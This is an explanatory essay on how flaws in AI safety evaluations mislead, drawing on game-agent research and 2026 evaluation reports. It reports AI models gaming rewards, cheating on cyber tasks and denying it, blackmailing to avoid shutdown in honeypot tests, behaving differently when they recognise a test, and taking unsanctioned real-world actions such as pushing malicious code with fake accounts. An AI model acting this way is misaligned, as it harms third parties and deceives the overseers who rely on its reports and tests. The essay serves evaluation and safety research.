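A low score will not necessarily rise soon. Pitfall! is more than forty years old, and the agents that Lintunen and Machado tested in 2026 still scored nothing on it after 200 million frames. It is more useful to find out what a model is missing than to predict whether its score will rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly on DiG-bench until the researchers told it the rules and the goal, so its low score would have been a poor predictor of its performance in a job where someone explains them.

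## What game results imply for safety evaluations

Safety evaluations test whether a model is dangerous because of what it can do or what it tends to do, and a flawed test can mislead differently in each case. In a test of whether a model could break into a bank's computers, for example, a misleadingly low score like Gemini 3.1 Pro's on DiG-bench would make a dangerous model look safe.

### Errors in opposite directions

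In a test for dangerous ability, evaluators ask the model to do something harmful under safe conditions, such as attacking a practice network. Failure suggests that it couldn't attack a real one. In a test of behaviour, evaluators put the model in a situation where it could do something wrong and record whether it does.

| Flaw | Test for dangerous ability | Test of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The harness supports the model poorly | Model looks safer than it is | Model may look safer, if it can't complete the harmful act |
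| The model trained on similar cases | Model looks more dangerous than it is | Model looks safer than it is |
| The model recognises the test | Model looks safer, if it holds back | Model looks safer, if it behaves better when tested |

People who compare coding scores worry mostly about contamination. In a test for dangerous abilities, contamination is less worrying because it inflates scores and so overstates the danger. A more worrying flaw in such a test is a harness that discards the model's reasoning, as ARC-AGI-3's standard harness does, because it can make the model look less capable than it is.

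When a test for dangerous abilities saturates, evaluators can no longer use it to rule out those abilities, whereas saturation of a coding benchmark leaves buyers unable to tell which of the leading models is best. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic, the developer.

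Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was rather uncertain about this even though it had extensive access to private data.

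### Agents that kept the skill and lost the goal

Behavioural tests are meant to show what a system will do in situations its training didn't cover. In Cobbe and colleagues' platform game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent earns the same reward whether it has learned to seek the coin or just to run right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated these possibilities in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with the coin in its usual place, then moved it to a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

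Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write the definition in roughly this form:

On the training levels: π ≈ π(R) ≈ π(R′)

On the test levels: π ≈ π(R′), but not π(R)

Here π is the agent's policy, and π(R) is a policy that maximises the reward R. R rewards getting the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. π(R) and π(R′) behave alike in training, so neither more practice on those levels nor a test on held-out levels from the same generator would show which one the agent had learned. An agent could therefore have the wrong goal even with a generalisation gap of zero.

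Even a score on altered levels can overstate how well an agent has learned the intended goal. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with the coin moved. A simple program that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, because it often ran into the coin by accident. The researchers attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent reached the far wall and jumped against it indefinitely, with the coin in view behind the agent.

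Looking inside the agent could also mislead evaluators. One part of the agent chooses actions, and another, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. They then made the wall passable. Someone who had examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, but all 114 times it got there, it ran through and kept going right.

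Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a second replication, in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had designed the failure.

The right goal isn't always clear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was an error depends on what the designers intended.

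### Scoring without doing the task

An agent can also fail at a task while its score rises. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent they had trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared, instead of finishing the race. Two years later, Patryk Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported an agent that found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert. After completing the first level, it hopped about in a way that earned a huge number of points without advancing to the second.

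Langosco and colleagues distinguish such cases from goal misgeneralisation. The boat earned a high reward because the reward didn't capture what its designers wanted, whereas the CoinRun agent earned a low reward on the altered levels even though the reward was correct. Evaluators can therefore detect the CoinRun agent's failure by moving the coin and checking the score, but they have to watch the boat play to detect its failure.

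The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An automatically scored test for dangerous abilities could therefore credit a model with an attack it never carried out. The transcript of that attempt would still be useful in a test of behaviour, where the cheating is itself the result.

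### Training on the test, and training on principles

The closest parallel to overfitting comes from a test in which a language model works as a company's agent. In one scenario, the model learns from emails that it faces shutdown and that Kyle, the man responsible, is having an affair, which it can threaten to expose. Other scenarios tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call these scenarios honeypots because each offers an unethical way to reach a goal.

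Claude Sonnet 4 did what the test tempted it to do in 22% of cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to lower this rate by training the model further on different kinds of examples. They measured the size of each set of examples in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| Additional training | Size | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
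| Declining to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first method helped surprisingly little, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very like the test. The examples worked far better when the responses also explained why the behaviour was right.

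Training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader automated audit, even when it reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots. The much smaller set of advice examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, did better in the audit than either large set, although it resembled the test much less. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypot-like situations, and Claude Opus 4.5 was not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

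Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

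The study attributes the original failure to a lack of variety in training, similar to the fixed coin in CoinRun. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of conversations without tools, so the model had little preparation for acting on its own. Adding tool descriptions to such conversations helped, even though the tools were never useful. As in CoinRun, the variety of the training mattered more than its similarity to the test.

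The quality of the writing mattered at least as much as the topic, so "principles generalise better" is too simple a summary. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

The researchers also compared many sets of examples on the same honeypots. Choosing a set by its honeypot score fits the model slightly to those honeypots, even if the set contains nothing like them. The broader audit is better evidence, though Anthropic also built it and the comparison used an older version. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its reward in training that encourages this.

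Few outsiders can make this kind of comparison. Companies publish scores on tests of behaviour, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests. A model trained on advice and one trained on honeypots could both score about 1%. Only someone who knew how each was trained, or who had a different test, could tell which score to trust.

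### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. The ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness. A model's output sometimes mentions that it may be in a test, but in other cases researchers can detect this suspicion only by examining the model's internal activity.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then gave it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice.

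| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Some simple arithmetic shows why that matters. If a model recognises a share r of its tests, the rate of misbehaviour that evaluators measure is

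measured rate = (1 − r) · m + r · t

where m is its rate when it doesn't recognise a test and t is its rate when it does. Suppose that m is 10% and that the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of them, the measured rate is 5.7%, so the test understates the problem by less than half. To bring the measured rate down to 0.1%, the model would have to recognise 99% of its tests.

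At the reported level, awareness of being tested would not by itself give a badly behaved model a nearly clean record. This assumes the model is no better at recognising the tests on which it would otherwise misbehave. It may well be better at recognising those, because a test that offers a strong temptation often needs a contrived story. The tools used to measure awareness may also miss some of it.

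Keeping a test secret prevents a model from memorising the right responses, but the model can still recognise that it is being tested, for example by noticing that the emails about Kyle's affair are suspiciously convenient. It needs only a general idea of what tests look like, and each new generation of models has more published material about testing to learn from. ARC Prize could prevent practice on its hidden games by making them unlike the public ones, but safety evaluators would have to make their tests look like ordinary work, which is probably harder.

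Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

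Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated is dangerous even if it would not attack people it knew were real.

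### What passing the tests allows evaluators to conclude

Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent tests. A model that misbehaved 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Evaluators could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate in such situations is below 1%. But a rate just below 1% could still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million similar situations. The calculation also doesn't apply to situations unlike the tests, just as KataGo's record against ordinary opponents didn't reveal its weakness to the ring attack.

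Developers therefore support claims of safety with several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models probably can't do much harm unnoticed, that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low, and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. The last claim rests on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the details of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. The report also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave. It rates the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in the previous report.

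METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm as of July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

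The review was fairly lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Their limited access is a reason to be cautious about both their agreement and their criticism.

If a model is safe mainly because it lacks certain abilities, evaluators need tests that can show it still lacks those abilities. METR's hardest software tasks had already failed to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, and Anthropic's best research tasks had saturated. As models improve, the case for safety will have to rest more on tests of behaviour, which are weaker evidence when a model has practised on similar cases or recognises the tests.

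Actual use offers some evidence that doesn't depend on staged tests. In its March review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without major incidents. But such evidence is available only after release, and weeks of ordinary work may include few opportunities for serious harm.

### Developers' replies, and where the analogy breaks down

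Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common, or models' hidden abilities stronger, than the company believes. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved that, recognising a test would not distort the results. Evaluators could check this by comparing a model's behaviour in scenarios that differ only in how obviously they are tests.

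Anthropic was less convincing when its models broke into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that this error, rather than misaligned goals, was the best explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company later backed away from this claim and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded it could have handled the matter better. The error explains how Claude could reach outside systems and partly excuses it for misjudging them. But AISI's later experiments suggest that models can conclude on poor grounds that they are in a simulation, so the false briefing is probably not the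 whole explanation.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the investigations of the AISI incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. Researchers never had this disagreement about CoinRun, whose agents did the same thing in training and in the test. The researchers only had to move the coin to see what the agents were doing.

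A developer can also tell a language model in words which goal is intended, whereas the CoinRun agents had only a reward to learn from, and that reward fitted two goals equally well. The success of training on advice and explanations suggests that telling the model helps. However, Mythos 5 could state that an attack would harm real people and still carry it out in AISI's recreated tests, so a correct answer about the goal doesn't guarantee matching behaviour.

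Finally, game researchers can make a test completely faithful at no risk, because the game is the whole world in which the agent acts. Evaluators who want to know how a model would treat real people and networks must either use imitations, which the model may recognise, or allow some contact with real ones. After the July incident, AISI stopped giving models internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. This change made the tests safer but may also make them easier to recognise.
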